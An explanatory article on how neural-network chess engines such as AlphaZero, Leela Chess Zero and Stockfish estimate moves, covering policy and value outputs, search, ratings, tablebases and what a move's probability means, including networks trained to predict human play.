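# Neural network chess engines: how networks estimate the best move and how search refines the estimate

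## Chess engines, their neural networks and their search

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a score for how good the position is for the side to move. Players use engines to check their games and prepare openings, and programmers enter them in engine tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's engines are far stronger.

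Most leading engines now contain a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable constants that a computer has fitted to examples. In engines of the kind DeepMind introduced with AlphaZero in 2017, the network gives every legal move a probability before the engine has examined any continuation. The engine then searches through continuations and chooses a move, which is often but not always the one the network gave the highest probability.

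### Positions and the game tree

A chess position consists of the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain and whether a pawn may capture en passant (a special capture available for one turn only). Each legal move, meaning a move the rules allow in that position, leads to a new position in which the opponent has legal moves too, and so on until checkmate or a draw. These continuations form the game tree. The current position is its root, each move is a branch, and each position is a node. Chess players count a turn by White and the reply by Black as one move, so programmers call a single turn a half-move.

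Suppose White opens with a pawn to d4, Black replies with a pawn to e6, White moves a second pawn to c4, and Black moves a bishop to b4, giving check. White has four legal moves, all of which block the check: bishop to d2, knight to c3, knight to d2 and queen to d2. The queen move is a blunder, because Black's bishop takes the queen and White gets only the bishop in return.

Most chess positions have far more than four branches. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated the size of the tree for an ordinary game, and Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, retraces the arithmetic. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. Three moves by each side give about a billion lines, and a typical game of 40 moves gives about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰.

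The number of different positions is much smaller, since many orders of moves lead to the same position, but it is still far too large to examine in full. According to *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021), Chinchalkar proved in 1996 that there are at most about 1.78 × 10⁴⁶ positions. Tromp later estimated the number at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. Tromp drew two million positions at random and, with helpers, determined whether each could be reached in a legal game. Exact results exist only for endings with up to seven pieces, in databases called tablebases. Sadmine, Husna and Müller use tablebases to count engines' mistakes in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*.

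### Search and evaluation

An engine can almost never search to the end of the game, so it has to stop earlier and estimate who stands better in an unfinished position. It therefore needs both a search and an evaluation. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a well-known attack, the Greek gift, to show how the two work together. White has the same material as Black and perhaps a little more space, so an evaluation of the position as it stands gives White a small advantage. But White can sacrifice a bishop for the pawn on h7, next to Black's king, and after the king captures, a knight gives check from g5. White then either checkmates or wins material. The resulting positions are easy to evaluate, and their evaluations replace the first estimate with a large advantage for White.

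Minimax is the oldest rule for carrying evaluations back to the root. It gives each position the score of the continuation that is best for the side to move, which on the opponent's turn is the one that is worst for the engine. AlphaZero and its descendants average the evaluations instead, and use a rule to choose which branch to examine next.

For decades, evaluation was the weak part of chess engines. Programmers wrote formulas that counted material and added terms for features such as king safety and pawn structure, but much of what strong players know could not be written as a formula. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad move the program kept making, hoping to program a fix, but the player told him only that one doesn't play like that.

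### What the network computes

A neural network avoids this difficulty because nobody has to put the knowledge into words. Klein starts with the line y = ax + b, which is required to pass through two points, (0, 5/3) and (1, 2/3). These points determine the constants, a = −1 and b = 5/3, and the formula then gives a y for every x, including values that were not among the examples. A neural network is a far more flexible function with far more constants, called weights, and no one can solve for them directly. Instead, a computer trains the network by running it on an example, comparing the output with the desired one, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The weights no longer change during a game.

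The input has to be numerical too. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero's network receives 119 eight-by-eight grids. Twelve of them show where each type of piece stands, six for each side. Similar grids show the positions after the previous seven half-moves, and others encode information such as castling rights and the side to move. Layers of arithmetic turn these numbers into two outputs, the policy and the value.

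The policy is a set of probabilities over the legal moves, which sum to 1. In the position with the check on b4, a network might give these figures (they are made up):

| White's move | Policy |
|---|---|
| Bishop to d2 | 0.46 |
| Knight to c3 | 0.33 |
| Knight to d2 | 0.20 |
| Queen to d2 | 0.01 |

The policy output of Lc0, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, has 1,862 entries, one for every move that could be legal in some position. The engine discards the entries for moves that are illegal in the current position and rescales the rest.

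The value is an estimate of the game's result from this position. Lc0's network expresses it as three probabilities, such as 0.30 for a White win, 0.50 for a draw and 0.20 for a loss. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, so White's expected score is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Many programs use a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), where the same estimate is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. AlphaZero's network gave only a single number on this scale. The three probabilities carry more information, because an expected score of 0.55 could also come from a 0.55 probability of a win and a 0.45 probability of a loss, with no chance of a draw.

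The value of 0.55 rates the position as a whole and does not rank White's four moves. To compare moves by value, the engine has to make each one on its internal board and run the network again on the resulting position. After queen to d2, for example, the network might give White an expected score of 0.05. The policy ranks all four moves in a single run, which makes it useful for deciding which moves to search first.

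### The engines

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero and described it in papers in 2017 and 2018, but never released the program. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, learned by playing against itself, and outplayed the Stockfish of the time, which did not yet have a neural network.

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a public project based on the same idea. Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started it by adapting a Go program, and volunteers lend their computers to play the training games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Since 2022 its networks have been transformers, the design behind large language models. They are large, so Lc0 needs a graphics card to run them quickly.

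Stockfish, also open-source, belongs to an older line of engines. It uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that abandons a branch once it can no longer affect the choice of move, and other shortcuts that skip unpromising variations or search them less deeply. In version 12, the Stockfish developers added a small network to the engine's evaluation, of a type first used for shogi, or Japanese chess. This type is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", because the program recalculates only part of the first layer when a piece moves. The network is fast enough to evaluate a very large number of nodes on an ordinary processor, and it outputs an evaluation but no policy. The two lines of engines are no longer quite separate, since the Stockfish team trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored.

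The last group of engines does not search a tree of continuations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) lists these searchless systems as a third kind of engine, alongside the Stockfish and AlphaZero types. Its example is a transformer with 270 million weights that Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and that reached grandmaster level.

### Ratings and current standing

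Engine strength usually appears as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human players. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) uses the example of two players rated 1750 and 1950. The 200-point gap gives a power of ten of 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. This differs from a 76% chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. Over 100 games, the same expected score could mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

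A rating comes from games against particular opponents under particular conditions, and it does not carry over to others. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* states that ratings only compare players within the same pool. DeepMind's searchless transformer is rated 2895 in fast games on Lichess, a public chess site, and that figure cannot be compared with an engine's rating on a computer list. Even lists from one organisation differ. The volunteers of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) test engines under several sets of conditions, and in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) reports ratings of 4093 and 3829 for Stockfish 18 on two lists that both use shuffled starting positions. Comparisons with people are even less reliable, because engines now play almost only against other engines. Pohl (2026), who runs a separate set of engine tests, calls the unit "Celo",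 for computer Elo, so that nobody mistakes the figures for human ratings.

Stockfish is ahead of Lc0 on two CCRL rating lists and in a recent match, but the size of its lead varies. On CCRL's list for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes, Stockfish had 3652 points and Lc0 had 3444 on 19 April 2026, according to Dionisopoulos and colleagues. In the conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), that 208-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 0.77 for Stockfish. The gap was smaller in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main engine tournament. Stockfish won 57.5 to 42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, which corresponds to a gap of 50 to 57 points in FIDE's table. On another CCRL list, Stockfish 18 has 4093 points and Lc0 has 4080, with a margin of error of 21 points after only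 463 games.

The rating gap between Lc0 and Stockfish is about 200 points, 50 points or close to zero, depending on the source. Hardware probably accounts for part of this variation, because Lc0's speed depends heavily on the graphics card while Stockfish uses none. Time limits, starting positions and opponents also differ, and the published figures do not separate the effects of these factors. A rating difference between engines therefore needs to be reported with its test conditions.

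Stockfish also has more close rivals than it used to. Lc0 won the TCEC title in 2019 and 2020, and Stockfish has won every season since. In the season that ended in April 2026, Lc0 missed the final, and Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless is first on the CCRL list just mentioned, but its eight-point lead over Stockfish 18 is within the margin of error.

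Stockfish 19 followed on 5 September 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18 in their own tests. CCRL was only starting to test it that week. Adding 44 to the April figure would combine results from two different rating pools.

### Puzzles as test positions

Games test an engine's overall strength, but it takes hundreds of them to separate two strong engines. Researchers use puzzles as a quicker, narrower test. A puzzle is a position in which one move is clearly better than the rest, often because it begins a forced win. The solver has to find that move and, in many collections, the correct follow-up moves too. The Greek gift would make a typical puzzle. In ordinary chess, several moves are often about equally good, so a high puzzle score shows skill at finding decisive moves but is weaker evidence of skill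 in quiet positions.

Puzzles can also show how an engine's choice changes during the search. Klein gives a position from a game that Max Euwe, later world champion, played in Amsterdam in 1927. White should advance a pawn to d5, which gives lasting control of the centre but no checkmate or immediate gain of material. Stockfish 12 first chooses a knight move to c3 and switches to the pawn advance only after searching for some time.

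## What makes a move the best one

Klein argues for the pawn advance in the Euwe position on practical grounds, and another strong player might weigh them differently. Chess also has an exact standard for judging moves, which follows from the rules alone.

### The result under perfect play

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so the result of a game depends only on the players' moves. Shannon drew on game theory to state that every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

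One can work out whether a position is won, lost or drawn for the side to move by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Checkmate is a loss for the side to move, and stalemate is a draw. One step earlier, a position is won if at least one legal move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise it is a draw. Applying this rule enough times would eventually classify the starting position. The number of steps is finite because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

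In symbols, let v(P) be 1, 0 or −1 if position P is won, drawn or lost for the side to move, and let P·m be the position after move m. Then

v(P) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −v(P·m).

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A best move is any move that reaches the maximum and so preserves the result. Other moves worsen the result, and no move can improve it. Lichess therefore tells its users that "good moves don't exist" from an engine's standpoint.

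Many positions have several best moves by this definition. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, give an endgame in which the king wins by moving to d3 or d5 but only draws by moving to c3. When they counted Lc0's mistakes in such endgames, they accepted any move that kept the result, however slowly it won. They also left out positions in which all moves lead to the same result, since no move there can be a mistake. This is true of every lost position, so all legal moves in a lost position count as best moves.

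Other positions have only one best move. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black could hold the draw on move 66 only by moving the bishop to h1, according to Lichess' *Op1*.

### Distance to mate

The exact standard is too coarse to guide play. Shannon observed that, to a perfect player, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. A program designed only to keep the win might move its pieces back and forth for dozens of moves before making progress. Programmers therefore rank winning moves by how far they are from the goal. The most direct measure is depth to mate, the number of moves to checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays as long as possible.

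Depth to mate can rank two moves in the wrong order. Suppose one move leads to mate in 60 but allows no capture or pawn move for the first 55 moves, and another leads to mate in 80 with a pawn move every 20. Depth to mate ranks the first move higher, but the opponent can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule before the mate arrives, while the slower route wins. Another count, DTZ50, measures the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate that keeps the win under that rule. Lichess describes it as the only common count that reliably avoids such draws when they can be avoided. IRL Chess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a real example of the conflict, an eight-piece position in which the win takes 584 moves and exists only if the players ignore the rule.

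### Centipawns

When an engine can't calculate the exact result of a move, it gives the move a graded score, traditionally in centipawns. A centipawn was originally a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Shannon's sample formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so an extra bishop was worth about 300 centipawns. Shannon recognized that such scores form a nearly continuous range, although the true value of a position can only be a win, draw or loss. He thought this was appropriate because, in practice, it is easy to win with an extra queen but may be very hard to win with an extra pawn.

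Stockfish's centipawn scores now represent winning chances rather than material. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) records that the developers rescaled the output so that +100 means a 50% chance of winning against Stockfish itself, playing at the same strength and at a fixed time limit. The developers refit the scale as the program improves, most recently on 1 September 2026, using about two million games. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a position that used to show +78 now shows about +100, but the engine's play did not change. A centipawn score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of Stockfish produced it.

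An engine's evaluation can also be wrong about the result. In a fortress, the side with less material has a defence that the opponent cannot break, so the position is a draw even though the material count suggests a win. Stockfish's developers list better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements in version 18, which implies that earlier versions misjudged more of them. An engine that overrates a fortress may steer into it and pass up a real win that it scored lower.

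### Expected score, and what a mistake costs

Lichess converts centipawns into a percentage with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

The constant comes from games between players rated about 2300. Although Lichess calls the result a chance of winning, the two sides' percentages always add up to 100, which leaves no separate share for draws. It is easier to read it as an expected score. An equal position gives 50%, +100 gives about 59% and +300 about 75%. The curve is steepest around zero and flattens towards both ends, so the same loss in centipawns costs less when one side is already far ahead. This is what a loss of 200 centipawns costs from four starting points:

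| Score before | Score after | Win% before | Win% after | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 59.1 | 40.9 | 18.2 |
| +300 | +100 | 75.1 | 59.1 | 16.0 |
| +500 | +300 | 86.3 | 75.1 | 11.2 |
| +1000 | +800 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 2.5 |

This gives a usable measure of a move's quality, namely its loss in expected score:

loss(m) = expected score after the best move − expected score after m.

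The loss is zero for a best move and positive for any other. In the position with the check on b4, if bishop to d2 is best with an expected score of 0.55 for White, and queen to d2 has an expected score of 0.05, the queen move loses 0.50. Lichess subtracts the percentage after the move from the percentage before it, which is equivalent if the engine has already found the best move and scored it correctly. If the engine underestimates a move until it is played, the subtraction can produce an apparent gain.

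Lichess's formula always rises with the centipawn score, so it changes the size of the differences between moves in a position but never their order. The order can change only if the estimate also accounts for how the opponent is likely to reply. Suppose a player can either exchange pieces into a dead draw or set a trap that loses to one precise reply and wins against all others. If opponents at a given level miss that reply 70% of the time, the trap has an expected score of 0.70 against them and the exchange 0.50. Against a perfect opponent, the trap scores 0 and the exchange still scores 0.50.

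An expected score therefore always assumes particular players. At +100, Lichess' curve gives an expected score of 59%. In the forum thread *Stockfish evaluation*, a user recalls from Stockfish's own graph that the engine wins 50% of such games against itself and draws the other 50%, which is an expected score of 75%. Some of this gap may come from the changes of scale, but stronger players also convert a given advantage into a win more reliably. They hold level positions better too. In the fit of September 2026, the draw rate is 98.7% when the score is 0.00. Between perfect players, the expected score could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a move could only lose nothing, half a point or a whole point. The exact standard is thus a special case of expected score, with two perfect players.

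### Tablebases

For positions with few pieces, programmers have carried out the backward reasoning in full. They start from every checkmate with a given set of pieces, mark the positions from which a player can force one, and continue until no new wins or losses appear. The remaining positions are draws. Because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, they have to build the smaller tables first. The finished table, called a tablebase, gives the result of each position and usually a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) remarks that "better" and "worse" lose their meaning in positions that a tablebase covers.

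Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of tablebases for all endings with up to seven pieces, kings included, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions with seven pieces alone. In February 2026 Lichess added part of the eight-piece endings, computed by Marc Bourzutschky. This part covers positions with at least one pair of opposing pawns, a white and a black pawn that stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads into the seven-piece tables, so Bourzutschky could solve these endings without solving all the others. They make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach, because the game begins with eight such pairs and one often survives.

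Lichess does not expect a complete set of eight-piece tables soon. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy, published a program that can in principle compute them on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). De Man expects the full set of 2,520 tables to take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, with storage and distribution as the main obstacles. One of the first two tables de Man generated covers four knights against two rooks. When the side with the knights is to move, it wins about 20% of the positions, draws 75% and loses 5%.

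Even a complete set of eight-piece tables would cover fewer than one in 10²⁵ of all legal positions, by Tromp's estimate of the total. Almost every decision in the opening and middlegame involves a position that is not in the tables.

### Oracles

For positions that no tablebase covers, researchers use an oracle, a stronger player or program whose judgement they treat as correct. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 as the oracle to train DeepMind's searchless transformer. They gave it a twentieth of a second for each legal move in a position, converted its scores to win percentages with the Lichess formula, and recorded the move with the highest percentage as the best one.

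Any such procedure adds its own choices to the definition of a best move. When several moves tied for the highest percentage, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily. They also set every forced mate that Stockfish found to 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in twelve look equally good in their data. Ties are fairly common even without such rounding. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, lecture notes on predicting human moves, reports exact ties for the top score in 8 to 10% of positions. In older data from the engine Rybka 3, when two moves tied, people chose the one the engine happened to list first 58% of the time. This was because the move listed second had generally scored lower at shallower search depths, so its merits were harder to see.

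Oracles also differ in strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, their oracle had a rating of 2711. The same Stockfish reached 2935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position, about the same total time, instead of dividing the time equally among the moves. Lc0, with a small search, was also stronger than the oracle, at 2858. A newer Stockfish would be a better oracle, but not fully independent of a Leela network, since Stockfish 19 was trained on positions that a Leela network had scored.

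### Probability in a game without chance

In a given position, a move either preserves the result or does not. A statement such as "this move is best with a probability of 70%" therefore reflects the limited information available to the person or program making the judgement, not how often the move is best across games that reach the position.

The bishop move from the 1984 match shows the difference. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that it was the only move that held the draw, and the eight-piece tables have since confirmed it. An analyst in 1990 might reasonably have given that claim a probability of 70%. Today it is certain, though the position is the same. Two analysts in 1990 could also have given different probabilities without either making an error, if one had studied more variations than the other.

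When an oracle defines the best move, the probability that a move is best is the probability that the oracle will choose it. One can be 95% sure that Stockfish will choose a certain move and only 70% sure that the move holds the draw. The oracle's choice is also usually fixed in advance, since a program with the same settings and search budget tends to return the same move. Lc0's behaviour becomes partly random when several processor threads work together, so Haque and colleagues ran it on a single thread.

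Moves can also tie for best. After the check on b4, White might have three moves that all preserve the result. Someone could reasonably give each of them a 95% probability of being a best move and the queen move 1%, for a total of 286%. A policy's numbers sum to 1, so they cannot be probabilities of this kind, but they could be the probabilities that a judge who must name a single move will name each of the four.

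## What the network's move probabilities mean

In the position with the check on b4, the example policy gave bishop to d2 a probability of 0.46. That could be an estimate of how often an oracle would name the move, what share of a search would be spent on it, or how often people would play it. Which of these it estimates depends on the training examples, but the network calculates it in much the same way in every case.

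### From scores to probabilities

The network's last layer gives each move a score, which can be any positive or negative number. Programmers call these scores logits.

Recent Lc0 networks compute a score for each pair of origin and destination squares. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The network computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for each of the 64 squares, one for the square as the origin of a move and one for the square as a destination. To score the bishop's move from c1 to d2, it multiplies the origin vector of c1 by the destination vector of d2, entry by entry, then adds up the products and scales the sum by a fixed factor. Many of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs are moves that no piece could ever make. Castling counts as a king move of two squares. A pawn that reaches the last rank can become a knight, bishop, rook or queen, so the network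 computes an extra adjustment for each of these.

The program then discards the illegal moves. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) does this by setting their scores to minus infinity, which the next step turns into a probability of zero.

That step is the softmax function. If z(m) is the score of move m, then

p(m) = exp(z(m)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T),

where the sum runs over all legal moves k, and T is a constant, the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. With T = 1, the following made-up scores produce the example policy:

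| White's move | Score | Policy at T = 1 | Policy at T = 1.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d2 | 3.83 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knight to c3 | 3.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Knight to d2 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Queen to d2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Bishop to d2 scores 0.33 more than knight to c3, which makes it exp(0.33), or about 1.4, times as probable. A higher temperature evens out the policy but never changes the order of the moves.

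Training normally uses a temperature of 1, but Lc0 uses 1.36 by default when it plays, according to its *Engine parameters*. The higher temperature makes the search's priors flatter than the trained policy, which widens the search. The interpretations below apply to the policy at a temperature of 1.

### The loss and its minimum

A training example pairs a position with a target, a set of numbers t(m), one for each legal move, that sum to 1. The computer compares the policy with the target by means of the cross-entropy loss,

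loss = −Σ t(m) × ln p(m),

and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all examples. If the target is a single move, with a 1 for that move and a 0 for every other, the loss is simply −ln p for that move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used this form to train Allie, a network that predicts human moves. With the example policy, the loss is 0.78 if the target is bishop to d2 and 4.61 if it is queen to d2.

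Now suppose that 100 training positions have different targets, but the network cannot tell them apart and gives all of them the same policy. Let t̄(m) be the average of their targets for move m. Since p(m) is the same in all 100 positions, their average loss is

−Σ t̄(m) × ln p(m).

The probabilities must sum to 1, so to find the minimum one adds the term λ(Σ p(m) − 1) and sets the derivative for each move to zero. This gives −t̄(m)/p(m) + λ = 0, or p(m) = t̄(m)/λ. The policy and the average target both sum to 1, so λ = 1 and

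p(m) = t̄(m).

The policy with the lowest loss is therefore the average target. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) contains a proof of this kind. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) shows by a different argument that no other policy has an equally low loss.

If the average target is 0.60 for move A and 0.40 for move B, for example, a policy that matches it has an average loss of 0.673. The loss is 0.693 for a policy of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.778 for 0.80 and 0.20. It rises to 1.848 for 0.99 and 0.01, because that policy gives almost no probability to B, which makes up 40% of the target.

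Sometimes a network cannot tell two positions apart because its input is identical. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on human games, one with the players' clock times as input and one without. People play worse as time runs out, and their moves lost an average of 60 centipawns when they had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each network's policy and measured their quality. The network without clock times played worse than people with plenty of time but about 15 centipawns per move better than people in severe time trouble, as one would expect from a single policy averaged over all clock times. The moves of the network with clock times stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout.

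More often, the positions differ but the network has too few weights, or too few similar examples, to separate them. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a study that adapted networks to 400 individual players, reports that by the 30th half-move only 0.02% of positions had occurred in the training games. In almost every middlegame position, the network therefore generalises from other positions, and its policy only approximates the average target.

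### Three training targets

When an oracle selects one best move per position, the target is 1 for that move and 0 for the rest, as it is for some networks trained on Stockfish's analysis. A move's average target is then the share of positions in which the oracle selects it. A policy of 0.46 for bishop to d2 means that the oracle would select that move in an estimated 46% of the positions that the network cannot distinguish from this one. This can differ from the probability that bishop to d2 is a best move, because several moves can tie for best and the oracle selects only one.

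AlphaZero and Lc0 instead use each move's share of the search's visits as its target. In the forum thread *Policy training in Alpha Zero, LC0* (2018), the programmer chrisw asked whether the target was a 1 for the move played, and others replied that it was the visit frequency. One of them, Álvaro Begué, added that a 1 for the move played can serve as the target when training from ordinary game records, which contain no visit counts.

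With this target, a policy of 0.46 for bishop to d2 means a search would spend an estimated 46% of its visits on that move. The estimate applies to searches like those in the training data. Monroe and colleagues trained on Lc0 games with 600 nodes per move, and a search of a million nodes might divide its visits quite differently.

Programs can also apply a temperature τ to the visit shares, separate from the one in the softmax. They raise each share to the power 1/τ, rescale the results to sum to 1, and pick a move at random with these probabilities. At τ = 0.5, visit shares of 60% and 40% become probabilities of 69% and 31%. A post in the thread *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl* argues that the training target should be the unadjusted shares, and that the AlphaGo Zero paper is confusing because it uses one symbol for both the adjusted and unadjusted shares. If a program trained on the adjusted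 shares, its policy would estimate those instead.

For a network trained on human games, the target is 1 for the move the player chose and 0 for every other move. Averaged over the games that reach a position, a move's target is the share of players who chose it, so the policy estimates the probability that someone like the players in the training games would play the move. If the network also receives ratings as input, the estimate is for players with those ratings. A blunder such as queen to d2 could therefore have a much higher probability for a beginner than for a master.

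The choice of training target makes a large difference. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested several networks on the same positions from human blitz games. The top choice of an Lc0 network trained on search visits matched the human move in 41.3% of positions, compared with 52.3% for Maia-2 and 56.4% for Allie, both trained on human games. On average, the three networks gave the human move a probability of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively. The Lc0 network was not trained to predict human moves, so its lower figures do not show that it is worse at chess.

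Chess writers often read Lc0's policy as a measure of how natural a move looks. In *Identifying Brilliant Moves With Leela Chess Zero*, the blogger jk_182 looked for surprising moves by selecting Stockfish's first choices that had a policy below 2.5%. The method found two famous moves, Shirov's bishop sacrifice on h3 against Topalov in 1998 (1.34%) and Fischer's rook move to f6 against Benko in 1963 (1.4%). It also found a rook move by Petrosian with a policy of 0.92%, which jk_182 would not call brilliant because White had many other good options. When several moves are good, the probability is split among them, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that a move is hard to find.

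### One policy from two patterns of search

The policy estimates a move's average share of visits, which does not determine how often the search will choose that move. Suppose there are two sets of 100 positions, where every position has two sensible moves, A and B, and is searched for 600 visits. The network cannot tell the positions within each set apart.

| | Visits to A and B | Average target | Policy after ideal training | A is the search choice |
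|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided searches | 360 and 240 in all 100 positions | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 100% |
| One-sided searches | 600 and 0 in 60 positions, 0 and 600 in 40 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 60% |

The engine always plays A in the divided searches, where A always gets the most visits, but it plays B in 40 positions in the one-sided searches. The policy and the average loss, 0.673, are the same in both sets because they depend only on the average target, so only the original visit counts distinguish the two sets.

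*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves, for a simpler model with two possible labels, that training on the exact label probabilities has the same minimum as training on an unlimited number of single labels drawn with those probabilities. With limited data, the single labels are noisier, so the two kinds of training can reach different solutions.

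The gap can be wider than in these two sets. Suppose A gets every visit in 21 positions and 49.4% of the visits in the other 79. Its average share is still 60%, and it is still the network's top choice, but the engine plays B in 79 of the 100 positions. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely in real data, but it shows that a policy of 0.60 doesn't by itself guarantee that the engine will usually play A.

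Lc0's introduction to AlphaZero describes the policy as the likelihood that each move will be played. This is accurate when the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, but not when it always plays the most-visited move, as it does in the table. To estimate how often the search will choose each move, the network would have to train on a target of 1 for the most-visited move and 0 for the others, which treats the search's choice as correct. The policy for A would then be 1.00 for the divided searches and 0.60 for the one-sided ones.

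### Networks that predict human moves

Human games have no visit counts, so the training target is simply the move the player chose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that existing engines, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, predicted human moves poorly. It introduced Maia, a set of nine networks for players of different ratings. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. Maia-3 uses the square-pair design described above.

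The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's top choice is the move the person played. Monroe and colleagues compare these networks on the test set Zhang and colleagues assembled for Allie. The set contains 884,049 positions from blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. It excludes the first five moves by each side, which a network can memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

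| Network | Weights | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, policy only | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-3 was the best published predictor until November 2026, when Dziwniel and Lu reported a network of the same size that also uses clock times. On newer games, filtered the way Maia-3's developers filter theirs, the new network matched 57.9% of moves and Maia-3 matched 57.5%. With time trouble and faster games included, the figures were 56.8% and 55.5%. These figures are not comparable with results on other test sets, such as the 53.25% that Tang and colleagues report for Maia-2 on slower "rapid" games or the 55.23% that Tarun Kumar S reports for Otter on a different set of rapid games.

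A score of 57.1% should be compared with a maximum below 100%, because players choose different moves in the same position. If half of all players choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third, a perfect policy would give those moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and its top choice would match only half the time. The maximum accuracy is the average share of players who choose the most popular move, which nobody knows exactly. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players, whose moves vary a great deal. Their smallest main version of Maia-3 has an average loss of 1.387, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among about four moves (exp(1.387)). The network thus gives little probability to most of the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position.

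Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from information the network lacks. When McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues adapted Maia to individual players, accuracy rose by four to five percentage points. This required thousands of recorded games per player, and with only 1,000 games the adapted networks did worse than the originals. In a controlled comparison by Dziwniel and Lu, adding clock times raised accuracy by 0.7 points overall and by 2.5 points in severe time trouble.

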